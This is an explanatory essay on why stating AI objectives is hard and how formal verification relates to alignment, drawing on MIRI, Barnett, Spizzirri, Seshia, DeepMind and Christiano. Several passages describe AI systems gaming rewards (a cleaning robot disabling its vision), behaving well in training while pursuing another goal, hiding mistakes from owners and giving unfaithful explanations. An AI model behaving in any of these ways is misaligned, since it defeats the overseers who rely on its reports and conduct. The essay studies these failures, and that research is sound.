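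The other solution is to keep changing the proxy. Suppose the office robot spends nine hours cleaning and one hour watering. An extra hour of watering is worth more than an extra hour of cleaning, so its owner tells it to water more until an extra hour of either is worth the same, at five hours each. The owner never has to write down the whole objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this kind of supervision improves the outcome if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from revising its instructions. If the robot may waste resources without limit, the only safe instruction is to switch off at once.

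A simpler remedy is to optimize less. A robot that stopped at six hours of cleaning would lose almost nothing. Soares called limited optimization a promising direction in a footnote, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several later papers on it. The theorem covers only systems that optimize a fixed proxy as far as possible.

### Accidents with the right objective

Amodei and colleagues did not trace every accident to a badly written objective. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, and used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

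| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| The objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone because it can't ask about every object |
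| The objective is right but badly learned | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but badly learned | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor |

Only two of the five problems come from writing the wrong objective. MIRI's agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, also listed value specification as just one of three research areas, after highly reliable agents and error tolerance. Calling it "the hard problem" therefore slightly overstates what these researchers believed. They thought stating the objective was one of several hard problems, and that ordinary engineering would not solve it.

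Machine learning then added another difficulty. Soares warns in his paper's abstract that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which suggests that programmers put a goal directly into the machine. With a neural network, the designers instead choose an objective function, and training adjusts the network until its behavior scores well. The network may then pursue that objective, or something else that happened to score just as well.

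A cleaning robot's reward might correctly measure how clean the floor is. But if the robot trains only in offices where all the dirt is under the desks, wanting clean floors and wanting to sweep under desks would earn the same reward. In a building with dirty corridors, a robot that had learned the second goal would competently sweep under the desks and ignore the corridors. A more capable system might work out what its trainers reward and do it during training, while pursuing a different goal.

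*Inner alignment*, a term from 2019, is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing the right objective, and it overlaps heavily with value specification. Under this distinction, even a perfect statement of what people want would solve only part of the problem. Soares had anticipated something like this when he noted that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

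### Did language models solve it?

Yudkowsky had suggested that tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces might satisfy Hibbard's happiness detector. In *Magical Categories* he quotes Hibbard's reply that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled so easily. According to Soares, Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal. But machines did become much better at recognizing what people mean before anyone built a superintelligence.

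In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should revise their views in light of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year. He separated the task of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the task of making an AI system care about maximizing that function. Barnett thought GPT-4 had come close to completing the first task, because anybody could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people.

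Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had considered the first task hard. The talk used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into the system's *preferences*, and that this was harder because the right thing was complicated. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little, but the lack of them is not what stops people from building one.

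Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expects preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. He argues that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, because they make it worse at many tasks, so training tends to correct them. A system with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. A commenter writing as 1a3orn objected that trainers decide what to penalize. If half the training examples concern good behavior, training penalizes bad behavior as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that a system with an unrelated goal could behave well in training because it had inferred that doing so served its goal. It would get the same reward as a system with the intended goal, so training would not favor the intended goal.

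Soares replied that the hard part of specification was picking out something that remains good when a powerful system optimizes for it, not answering everyday moral questions. Suppose a model rates 1,000 plans, gets 999 of them right, and gives its highest rating to a terrible one. Someone who checks a few ratings at random will probably conclude that the model is reliable, but a system that searches for the highest rating will choose the terrible plan every time.

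Soares also thought that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the whole problem, and that most of the rest was inner alignment. He recalled that the abstract of his value learning paper had warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. The abstract of the 2015 version instead warns of a poor fit between human intentions and formal specification, but the body of the paper contains both points. It explains that understanding an intention does not compel a machine to follow it, and it has a section called "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified".

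Barnett therefore seems to be right about the history, in that MIRI's researchers had thought it would be hard both to specify values and to make a system care about them. They had also expected language understanding to arrive much later than it did. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee systems as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

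GPT-4 most weakened the argument that relied on people being unable to list the parts of what they want. They still can't, but they may no longer need to if a model can supply the missing parts when asked. Its success does not imply that human values are simple, since the model stores its information about them in an enormous number of parameters. Good answers to ordinary questions also don't show what would happen if a much stronger system searched for plans that the model rates highly.

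One participant in the thread observed that a very short program could now point to human values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short program too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders reasonably answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks slowly, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and can write out its reasoning in words people can read.

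A year later Barnett restated his main point more narrowly. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow its given goal rigidly and to extremes. He argued that this worry was misguided as a description of language models, which usually do what the user means. This is a reasonable claim about how models respond to instructions, but it leaves open what training might produce in more powerful systems.

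### Specifications in plain English

AI companies now use this ability directly. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Both are specifications in ordinary language. A language model can at least try to follow a requirement such as "drive considerately", which no verifier can accept as input.

But nobody can check such a document the way engineers check a formula. Suppose a model must be both helpful and harmless, and someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer protects most people who ask but also helps the few who want to make a toxic gas. A realizability check cannot detect this conflict, because neither requirement is a formula. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar complaint about *constitutional AI*, a method in which a model criticizes and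 revises its own answers according to written principles. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless does not settle what it should do when the two conflict, so the model has to decide in each case.

Spizzirri goes much further in a paper that first appeared in December 2025, combining three ideas from philosophy to argue that no method that optimizes toward a fixed statement of values can be enough on its own. The argument covers reward functions, constitutions and statements of values learned from human choices.

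David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone *ought* to do. A person's preference for one answer over another might reflect a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more data about choices will not show which of these should count. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank things that, on Berlin's view, have no ranking. Designers can leave some options unranked, but the system still has to choose one of them when it acts.

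The last idea extends the *frame problem*, an old puzzle in AI about how a system can tell which facts matter to what it is doing. Spizzirri argues that AI systems change the world in ways that alter the meaning of the values they were given. For example, designers might ask for "transparency" and mean clear explanations. Later the system learns to write clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its decision. The original instruction does not distinguish these from faithful explanations. More human ratings may not help, because the raters cannot reliably tell which explanations are faithful.

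Spizzirri thinks these problems block each other's solutions. For example, designers could handle conflicting values by weighting them, but facts about what people choose do not determine the right weights, and any weights the designers pick may stop fitting once the concepts change. He rejects continual updates to the specification as a solution because each update has the same defects.

Spizzirri's conclusion is more modest than it first sounds, since he calls it a ceiling on these methods and grants that they have enormous practical value. His argument may also prove too much. Human judges and parents have to act on conflicting values whose meanings shift, yet people do not usually conclude that nobody can teach a child to behave well. Spizzirri would reply that people respond to reasons, while a system trained on a specification may only imitate this. But that is a separate claim about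 machines, which the three problems do not establish.

His dismissal of updating is also hard to reconcile with what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved. In their model, regularly revising the objective improves outcomes even though no version of it is ever complete. But they assume that a true utility function exists and that a person can tell at each step what matters most. Berlin would deny the first assumption. A powerful system might make the second false by changing the world faster than people can follow or by persuading them that all is well.

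## What did verification researchers believe about specification?

Verification researchers believed specification was hard, and perhaps impossible for some parts of an AI system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* lists formal specification as one of five challenges, along with modeling the environment, modeling systems that learn, building tools fast enough to verify them, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

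Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's usual example is a car that brakes automatically when its neural network detects an obstacle in a camera image. A formal specification of that network would need a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and they doubted that anybody could write one. Seshia (2021) asked in the slides for a talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The 2022 version of the paper, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that the problem is not specific to neural networks, because a pedestrian detector built in any other way would need the same definition.

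Engineers who test self-driving cars had noticed this too. Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems* (2015) repeats a joke that neural networks "don't have a spec, they just have a résumé".

Specification was already a burden in systems that didn't use machine learning. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, called it "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. For one study of an air traffic control design, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer needed less than 10 hours to check them. A follow-up study took over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each, or 135 hours in total. The inputs included models of the system as well as specifications, so these figures don't isolate the time spent on specification. Rozier also reported that some critical systems never had anything a formal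 methods researcher would recognize as requirements, and that other projects defined them only when testing began.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's answer was to "change the problem slightly" and write a *system-level specification*, a requirement on the behavior of the whole car. A car needs a pedestrian detector so that it can avoid hitting pedestrians, and engineers can specify avoiding a collision. The minimum-distance rule does this using the positions of the car and the obstacle, without referring to images or labels. For the parts, they suggested *specification mining*, which infers an approximate specification from data or recorded behavior.

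Engineers can also work backward from the rule to find out when the network's mistakes matter. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia did this for a simulated braking system in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, where *falsification* means searching for runs that break a specification. They replaced the network with much simpler stand-ins, such as one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the car breaks the rule only with the stand-in that is always wrong, the network's answers matter in that situation, and the search should concentrate on images from it.

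The car in the earlier example needed 10 meters to stop and had to stay at least 2 meters from any object. Suppose its camera takes a picture every meter, and the car brakes as soon as the network recognizes an object 13 meters ahead or closer.

| Distance at which the network first recognizes the object (m) | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Stops 3 m away | Met |
| 12 | Stops 2 m away | Met |
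| 11 | Stops 1 m away | Broken |
| 9 | Hits the object at 3.2 m/s | Broken |

A mistake at 40 meters has no effect, since the car would not brake yet. A mistake at 13 meters is harmless if the network gets the next picture right, but two mistakes in a row, at 13 and 12 meters, break the rule. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, because a network that misses only two pictures in a thousand could miss exactly those two. Seshia showed a real image network making both kinds of mistake, one "not of concern" and the other a hazard.

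This reduces the need for a definition but does not remove it, because the analyst still has to know which pictures contain an obstacle. That is easy in a simulator, where the obstacles were programmed in, but it means that whoever builds the simulator decides what counts as an obstacle. If the simulator contains cars and pedestrians but no deer, a proof about the simulated road does not cover deer. Part of the difficulty has moved from the specification, Φ, to the environment model, *E*. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry treated environment modeling as a separate challenge, and acknowledged that designers may not know how many other road users there are, let alone what they will do.

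The rule also refers to distances in the world, but the car has only its sensors. In *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) examine this kind of gap for robots in general, asking how the limits on what anyone can specify depend on what the terms in a specification refer to.

To verify a large system, engineers normally verify each part against its own specification and then show that the parts together satisfy the overall one. The requirement derived from the table looks like a specification for the network ("recognize the object at 13 or 12 meters"), but nobody could define "object" in terms of pixels. Seshia, Desai and colleagues conceded in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that constraints of this sort only guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network itself. Verifying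 such systems was still difficult in 2025, when Watson, Alur and colleagues attributed this difficulty in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* to the size of the networks and to environmental conditions that change and are hard to quantify.

### From "provably correct" to "ideally provable"

The goal of verified AI became more modest. The 2016 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* defined it as designing AI-based systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements. By 2017 the goal was "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness", and the 2020 and 2022 versions kept it.

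The 2017 version suggests a reason for the change. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expected that in many cases, including self-driving cars, it would be difficult or impossible to build a correct-by-construction system. This was because verification is usually undecidable for such systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question of this type, and because environments are hard to model. They recommended monitoring the system while it runs and having a simple, verified backup ready to take over. By 2022 they were firmer about the environment, saying there would always be some environments in which they had no provable guarantee. So their doubts about proof had grown mainly because of *S* and *E*, and they still thought they could state the requirement for the car.

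They also broadened their idea of a specification to include the rewards and costs of machine learning as well as constraints. The 2017 version called for verifiers that return a number instead of only yes or no. By 2022 the paper discussed combining yes-or-no and numerical specifications, for example in a hierarchy of logical and numerical rules. It pointed out that yes-or-no specifications are easier to combine with each other, while numerical ones work better with optimization.

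This brought reward functions, the main worry of alignment researchers, into the verification program. But the paper is mostly about how to express and combine such objectives, and little of it covers what happens when a system maximizes a reward that leaves something out.

The later versions also reported progress. In 2017 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expected to have results "in the years to come". Five years later they had two open-source tools, Scenic for describing environments and VerifAI for analyzing systems in them. They had applied both tools to industrial-scale driving and aerospace systems, and described this progress as a start.

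### Properties that researchers could write down

What can anyone specify about a neural network on its own? Seshia and colleagues found that surprisingly little had been written about this by 2018, despite growing interest in verifying networks. They collected the properties that researchers had used, sometimes without stating them as specifications. These are some of the main classes:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
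|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A small change to the input leaves the output the same | Faint noise does not change the label of a photo |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs that are equivalent for the task get the same output | A car is still a car after it moves to the left of the picture |
| Monotonicity | Raising a certain input never makes the output worse | A higher income, all else equal, never costs an applicant the loan |
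| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the output | The chance of approval is the same for every group |
| Input-output relation | If the input satisfies *P*, the output satisfies *Q* | If every input lies within given limits, so does the output |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training | A network trained on daytime roads drives only by day |

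They also covered properties that unfold over time, coverage goals for testing, and the correctness of the training algorithm.

Robustness is the simplest to write as a formula. If *f* is the network, *x* is one particular input, and δ is a change to it, a common version requires that

$$\text{size}(\delta) < \beta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x + \delta) = f(x)$$

where β limits how large the change may be. This formula never says what the right answer is. It compares two of the network's answers with each other, which is why a researcher can write it without defining a car or a pedestrian. Semantic invariance, monotonicity and fairness also compare answers with each other.

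The drawback is that a useless network can satisfy these properties. A loan network that rejects everybody is perfectly robust, since no change to an application affects the answer. It is also monotonic, because a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection, and every group has the same zero chance of approval. It passes for the same reason as the sorting program that always returned an empty list. The properties are still useful, but only when combined with something that pushes the network toward good answers, such as training on labeled examples.

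Verification researchers knew that these specifications were partial. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says that nobody can specify a deep learning model completely, and recommends research on necessary conditions for correctness. It also says that robustness stops making sense for a classifier if it has to hold for *every* input. Thousands of tiny changes can turn a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog. If no tiny change may ever alter the label, the final photo must still be labeled "cat", so a useful classifier has to break the rule for some inputs.

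For that reason, researchers usually checked robustness around particular examples whose labels they already knew. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data as specification" and argues that it limits every verification method that relies on it, however good the proof technique. A proof about one photo of a stop sign covers slightly altered copies of that photo, but may not cover a photo of the same sign taken from across the street.

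According to *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), researchers had not agreed on what counts as robustness to deliberate attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that each property had its own special-purpose techniques. It explained that there was no general specification language because learned models don't come with specifications. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise says that networks learn from examples, often without any high-level statement of requirements.

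One response was to use a second network to supply the missing definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training "specification networks" for narrow tasks, such as recognizing objects, and using them inside logical formulas. A rule could require a driving network to choose "decelerate" whenever the second network detects a stop sign. The paper suggests that regulators might provide such networks as official references. But a proof of that rule guarantees only that the driving network chooses "decelerate" when the second network detects a stop sign. If the second network misses a stop sign with snow on it, the car may drive past without violating the rule.

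### What DeepMind verified

Pushmeet Kohli led a team working on these problems at the AI company DeepMind. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, March 2019) described three approaches: searching for inputs that make a system fail, training systems to meet specifications, and proving that they do.

In their example of a failure, a network correctly classified a photo of a sloth with over 99 percent confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, the network was over 99 percent confident that the photo showed a race car.

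The search for failures worked on more than photos. On average, some of DeepMind's agents found their way through simulated mazes as well as people did. The team looked for the mazes these agents were worst at and found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Random testing almost never turned up such mazes. In related experiments, the team's methods took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days to find, if anyone had found them at all.

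To prove robustness, the team could not try every possible change to an image, because there are far too many. They calculated with ranges instead, a technique called *interval bound propagation*. Take an image with only two pixels, *a* and *b*. Suppose that a small change can put *a* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and that the network's first step is to compute

$$h = a - b$$

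The smallest possible *h* is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the network answers "sloth" whenever *h* is positive, this proves that no change within the allowed range will alter the answer.

The method can also fail to prove something true. Suppose the network has another step, *s* = *a* − *h*, and outputs "sloth" whenever *s* is positive. Since *h* is *a* − *b*, *s* always equals *b*, which is at least 0.1. But a calculation that uses only the ranges of *a* and *h* gives a lower bound for *s* of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. It does not account for *a* and *h* rising and falling together, so it cannot rule out a wrong answer. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer in a large network. The team trained networks so that the ranges stayed narrow, and developed a slower method that tightened them.

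With this training they lowered the best provable error rates on two standard image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photos. A provable error rate is an upper limit on how often any attacker could cause a mistake using changes of the allowed size. This was progress on a hard mathematical problem, but the property they proved was still that small changes to an image do not lead to a wrong label. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that most work so far had dealt with such changes, and wanted to move on to specifications that matter more directly in the real world.

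They also acknowledged that correct behavior is "often difficult to precisely state", and hoped that future systems would start from partial specifications and learn the rest from people's feedback. Yet the same post defines a bug as behavior inconsistent with a system's specification, "i.e. the intended functionality". This definition equates a specification with an intention. That is convenient when the property is robustness, but it skips the step that Hoare considered the most crucial in a software project.

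Kohli did address specification when he spoke at more length. In the podcast interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked whether it would be possible to verify formally that machine learning systems are safe. Kohli replied that a more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, since "you can only verify what you can specify". He expected verification to be very hard but thought researchers could work towards it. After all, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers still have good tools for proving that many particular programs do.

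Kohli was less sure how to specify a task. A system can score well on a set of labeled images without having solved image recognition. People explain tasks to each other using concepts they already share. If someone tells a child that a car is a thing with four wheels, and the child points at a four-wheeled scooter, the speaker can add that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it. By comparison, Kohli considered labeled examples a very poor way to teach. His team could check a network against a concept written as an equation, but he did not know how to do this for a concept that nobody could write that way.

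DeepMind also had a team working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could in principle handle any problem. Kohli called it a sister team that shared techniques with his own, and said that value alignment and consistency with a specification were fundamentally quite similar problems. This evidence suggests that at least one leading verification researcher agreed with alignment researchers that stating what people want was harder than proving that a system does it.

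### Where the system-level answer stops working

Writing the specification for the whole system works well for collisions. Instruments can measure the distance between two vehicles, and people looking at the measurements will agree on whether the vehicles touched. Moving from the pedestrian detector to the whole car made the specification easier to write, because it could be stated in terms of distance instead of appearance.

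Other systems are not part of a larger machine that could be specified instead. Seshia and colleagues mention a network that decides on loan applications, which is itself the whole system under design. They suggest monotonicity and fairness as properties for it, but these leave most of the decision open. A bank could approve everyone who earns over $30,000 or everyone who earns over $60,000, and both policies are monotonic. To choose between them, somebody has to weigh the bank's losses against the harm of turning away people who would have repaid. Widening the specification to cover the bank and its customers makes it harder to write, because it brings in more people who want different things.

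An AI assistant that handles email, files and purchases is even harder to specify. Its owner can list some system-level events that must never happen, such as deleting a file without permission or spending more than $100. These rules are worth enforcing, and a verifier could check them without defining helpfulness. But an assistant that does nothing also obeys them all, so obeying them doesn't make an assistant helpful.

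A liveness property solves this easily for the car, because a destination has coordinates. The assistant's owner could require a reply to every message within ten minutes, but "Thanks, noted" would always satisfy that requirement. A better rule would have to define a good reply, and the system-level approach was supposed to make that kind of definition unnecessary.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry did not claim to have solved this. In the 2022 version of their paper, they wrote that tasks involving natural language, like perception tasks, are hard to formalize. They also explained that their views had been shaped largely by problems in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, though they believed the ideas applied more broadly. Their method probably applies to any system whose worst failures are measurable events, including an assistant that deletes files, but it helps much less with the rest of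 an assistant's job.

Kohli raised the same difficulty for AGI. A limited specification language can be enough for a system that works in one domain, but he asked what language would suit a machine that can work on anything. He thought people would need either a translator between human concepts and the machine's, or a machine whose concepts were already close enough to human ones. Wiblin asked how anyone could check that a system really understood the concepts behind the words. Kohli said "that's why we're all here", and agreed that one way was to change the situation and see whether the system could still do the task.

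## What did alignment researchers believe about formal verification?

Most alignment researchers who wrote about formal verification expected proofs to help if somebody could work out what to prove, but they disagreed about how likely that was. MIRI began by insisting on proof, and a decade later another group of alignment researchers was looking for something less strict than proof.

### "If we prove it correct, it might work"

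People often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI, where "friendly" was MIRI's early word for a machine that is good for humanity. In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried to clear this up with MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

His main evidence came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number, and people called such systems "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick its user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its definition of an attack did not include this one. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 a team published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, and two years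 later another team showed that it was easy to break. One of the original proofs, only four pages long, contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser expected any proof about AI to have the same two weaknesses: nobody could be certain that a formal specification of friendliness captured everything people care about, or that the reasoning was free of mistakes. He thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security or safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

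Muehlhauser still wanted proofs. MIRI said a system would definitely fail without a proof of correctness, though it might fail even with one. He did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that perhaps only its top layer of control would be suitable for proof.

Yudkowsky probably had a different kind of proof in mind than his critics did. He was thinking about an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code, and he wanted it to prove that each rewrite was correct. If each of 10,000 rewrites independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided that the axioms are consistent, because the steps cannot fail independently. This is a good reason to want proofs for self-modification, but it doesn't help with the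 specification, because an AI that started with the wrong goal would still have it after 10,000 correct rewrites.

The claim that an unproven system "definitely" fails is much stronger, and Muehlhauser gave little argument for it. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant distinguished the claim that building powerful AI without something like a proof would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is, from the claim that catastrophe would be almost inevitable without a proof. The participant was unsure about the first and rejected the second. The second might be true if designers had to write a utility function and hand it to a perfect maximizer, but they have many other options.

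### Choosing the contract

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguished choosing what to prove from proving it. In a 2016 essay, he argued that alignment and computer security have nearly the same problems. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, his reasons were that an AI system in the real world has to withstand adversaries, and that an adversary will probably cause any serious failure before it happens naturally.

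Christiano nevertheless thought that formal verification, a standard tool for building secure systems, had little direct relevance to alignment. Engineers could use it to build a component that definitely satisfies some *contract*, a formal statement of how the component must behave. Working out which contract they should want seemed relevant to alignment to him, but he was "less excited" about better ways of proving that a component satisfies a particular one.

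Choosing the contract for a sorting program requires realizing that the output must be a permutation of the input. Proving that a program meets this contract is a separate job, and Christiano was content to leave such proofs to other people.

Christiano did not think the contract had to contain all of human values. In the comments on *Control and security*, a companion post, he doubted that eliciting people's values in detail was critical to controlling AI. He thought it mattered more that AI systems act effectively while letting people keep effective control over what they do next. This requirement is much shorter but still not a formula, and he acknowledged that an AI might have a bad conception of "effective control".

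In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai raised a related difficulty with Christiano's goal of building systems that withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computers could run. Wei Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write, and a search might miss weaknesses that a different AI could find. Christiano replied that the only serious candidate was *adversarial training*, in which a second system looks for inputs that make the first one fail, and the first one trains on them.

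### Three ways to do without a written specification

By February 2018 Christiano was more hopeful about verification. In a post on how to stop machine learning systems from ever failing catastrophically, he listed it alongside adversarial training and *transparency*, which means looking inside a model to understand what it is doing.

Christiano was mostly concerned with *malign* failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. An assistant that hides its mistakes so that its owner will keep using it has failed malignly, whereas crashing halfway through an email is an ordinary failure. He also assumed an overseer, a person or group with AI help, who is considerably smarter than the model in training and could probably recognize a malign failure from the model's input and output. He aimed for a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

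Adversarial training cannot guarantee this, because the adversary may miss a failure. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, so testers would probably never see the 30th. But a million copies of the model in use could together run into it in about 18 minutes.

A proof would cover all inputs at once. Christiano saw at least two obstacles, complexity and specification. Modern models are very complex, but he thought researchers might train a model to be easy to verify and then prove only a simple property that it satisfies with room to spare. Specification looked at first sight like "an unfixable deal-breaker". If *f* is the model and *J* is the overseer's judgment, the verifier has to prove

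$$\text{for every input } x:\quad J(x, f(x)) = \text{acceptable}$$

and *J* is not a formula or a program. Christiano suggested three ways around this.

Researchers could train another, slower model to predict the overseer's judgments, and use it as *J*. This moves the problem to the new model, which might predict badly, but Christiano thought it made the problem "one step better". An assistant may have to answer in a second, but the model of the overseer is only needed before the assistant is deployed, so it could spend an hour on each judgment and be more reliable. Researchers would then use verification to get a fast, reliable model from the slow one.

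One proposal was to start from something trusted and amplify it. *Amplification* is Christiano's term for building a more capable overseer out of a less capable one, for example by letting a person divide a hard question among many copies of an AI assistant. If researchers have a trusted model of one worker, they have a trusted model of the team. They can verify a new assistant against the team, build a stronger team from copies of that assistant, and repeat. The procedure resembles a proof by induction, so it needs a first case. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, with weaker models, or with a simple, explicit core of reasoning in place of a human.

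One idea was to verify systems without an explicit specification. It starts from an adversary who looks for inputs that make the system fail. There are far too many inputs to check one by one, so verification methods shorten the job by giving an imaginary adversary *more* freedom than a real one has. If even this adversary cannot make the system fail, no real one can.

DeepMind's calculation with ranges works this way. In the earlier two-pixel example, the adversary could choose two linked numbers separately, including a combination that no real image can produce. This extra freedom made the calculation short but caused a false alarm.

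Christiano proposed taking an outside judge of catastrophes, extending it to these impossible cases, and training an adversary against it. This would avoid having to write the judge down as a formula, but someone would still need to decide what it means for an impossible situation to be catastrophic. Christiano noted that the result would have a "subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate.

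He did not consider any of the three satisfactory by itself. He thought researchers could probably find partial solutions to both obstacles, but would have to combine these solutions with other methods.

### What each question to the overseer costs

Shah was less optimistic. When the post appeared again on the Alignment Forum, he commented that the need for a specification seemed like a deal-breaker for verification unless other methods supplied what was missing, since a major point in AI safety is that people cannot write down a good specification of what they want. He agreed that Christiano's plan could work in principle but expected it to be very slow, because most verification techniques rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, and consulting an overseer takes time.

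Suppose each input has 30 yes-or-no features and each judgment takes one minute. Training on 100,000 judgments would take 69 days. Checking every possible input would take more than a billion judgments, or about 2,000 years. When the specification is a formula, verifiers can usually avoid this by checking whole ranges of inputs together. If *J* is a person, a verifier can only get judgments one case at a time.

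Christiano replied that running the specification took only somewhat more compute than running the model, so the compute needed for verification should also increase only somewhat. Shah conceded this, but still suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more questions than training, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. Christiano did not think this was true in general. He argued that verification might not add much to the compute needed for training if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. For example, almost any untrained network would satisfy "never send the owner's password to a stranger", whereas writing useful emails takes most of a network's capacity. Shah agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstruction.

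So the two ended up with closer views than the word "deal-breaker" suggests. Neither gave a method or a measurement, and their disagreement about cost depended on systems nobody had built.

Other alignment researchers also saw a role for verification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), a research agenda for training systems on rewards learned from people's feedback, listed it as one of five ways to increase trust in a trained agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees.

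### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2015 paper that pointed out that nobody had a formal definition of "beneficial". Yet in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he called for *provably beneficial* AI. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them.

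Russell also sketched the kind of theorem he eventually wanted. Suppose a machine has certain components, connected in a certain way to each other and to the environment, and each component has a certain learning algorithm and internal reward. In that case, the machine will almost certainly serve people nearly as well as any machine with equal computing power and physical abilities could. If *V* is value for humans, *b* is the machine's behavior and *b*\* is the best achievable behavior, the conclusion has roughly this form:

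$$\Pr\big[\,V(b) \ge V(b^*) - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - p$$

Here ε is how far the machine may fall short and *p* is the chance that it does worse than that.

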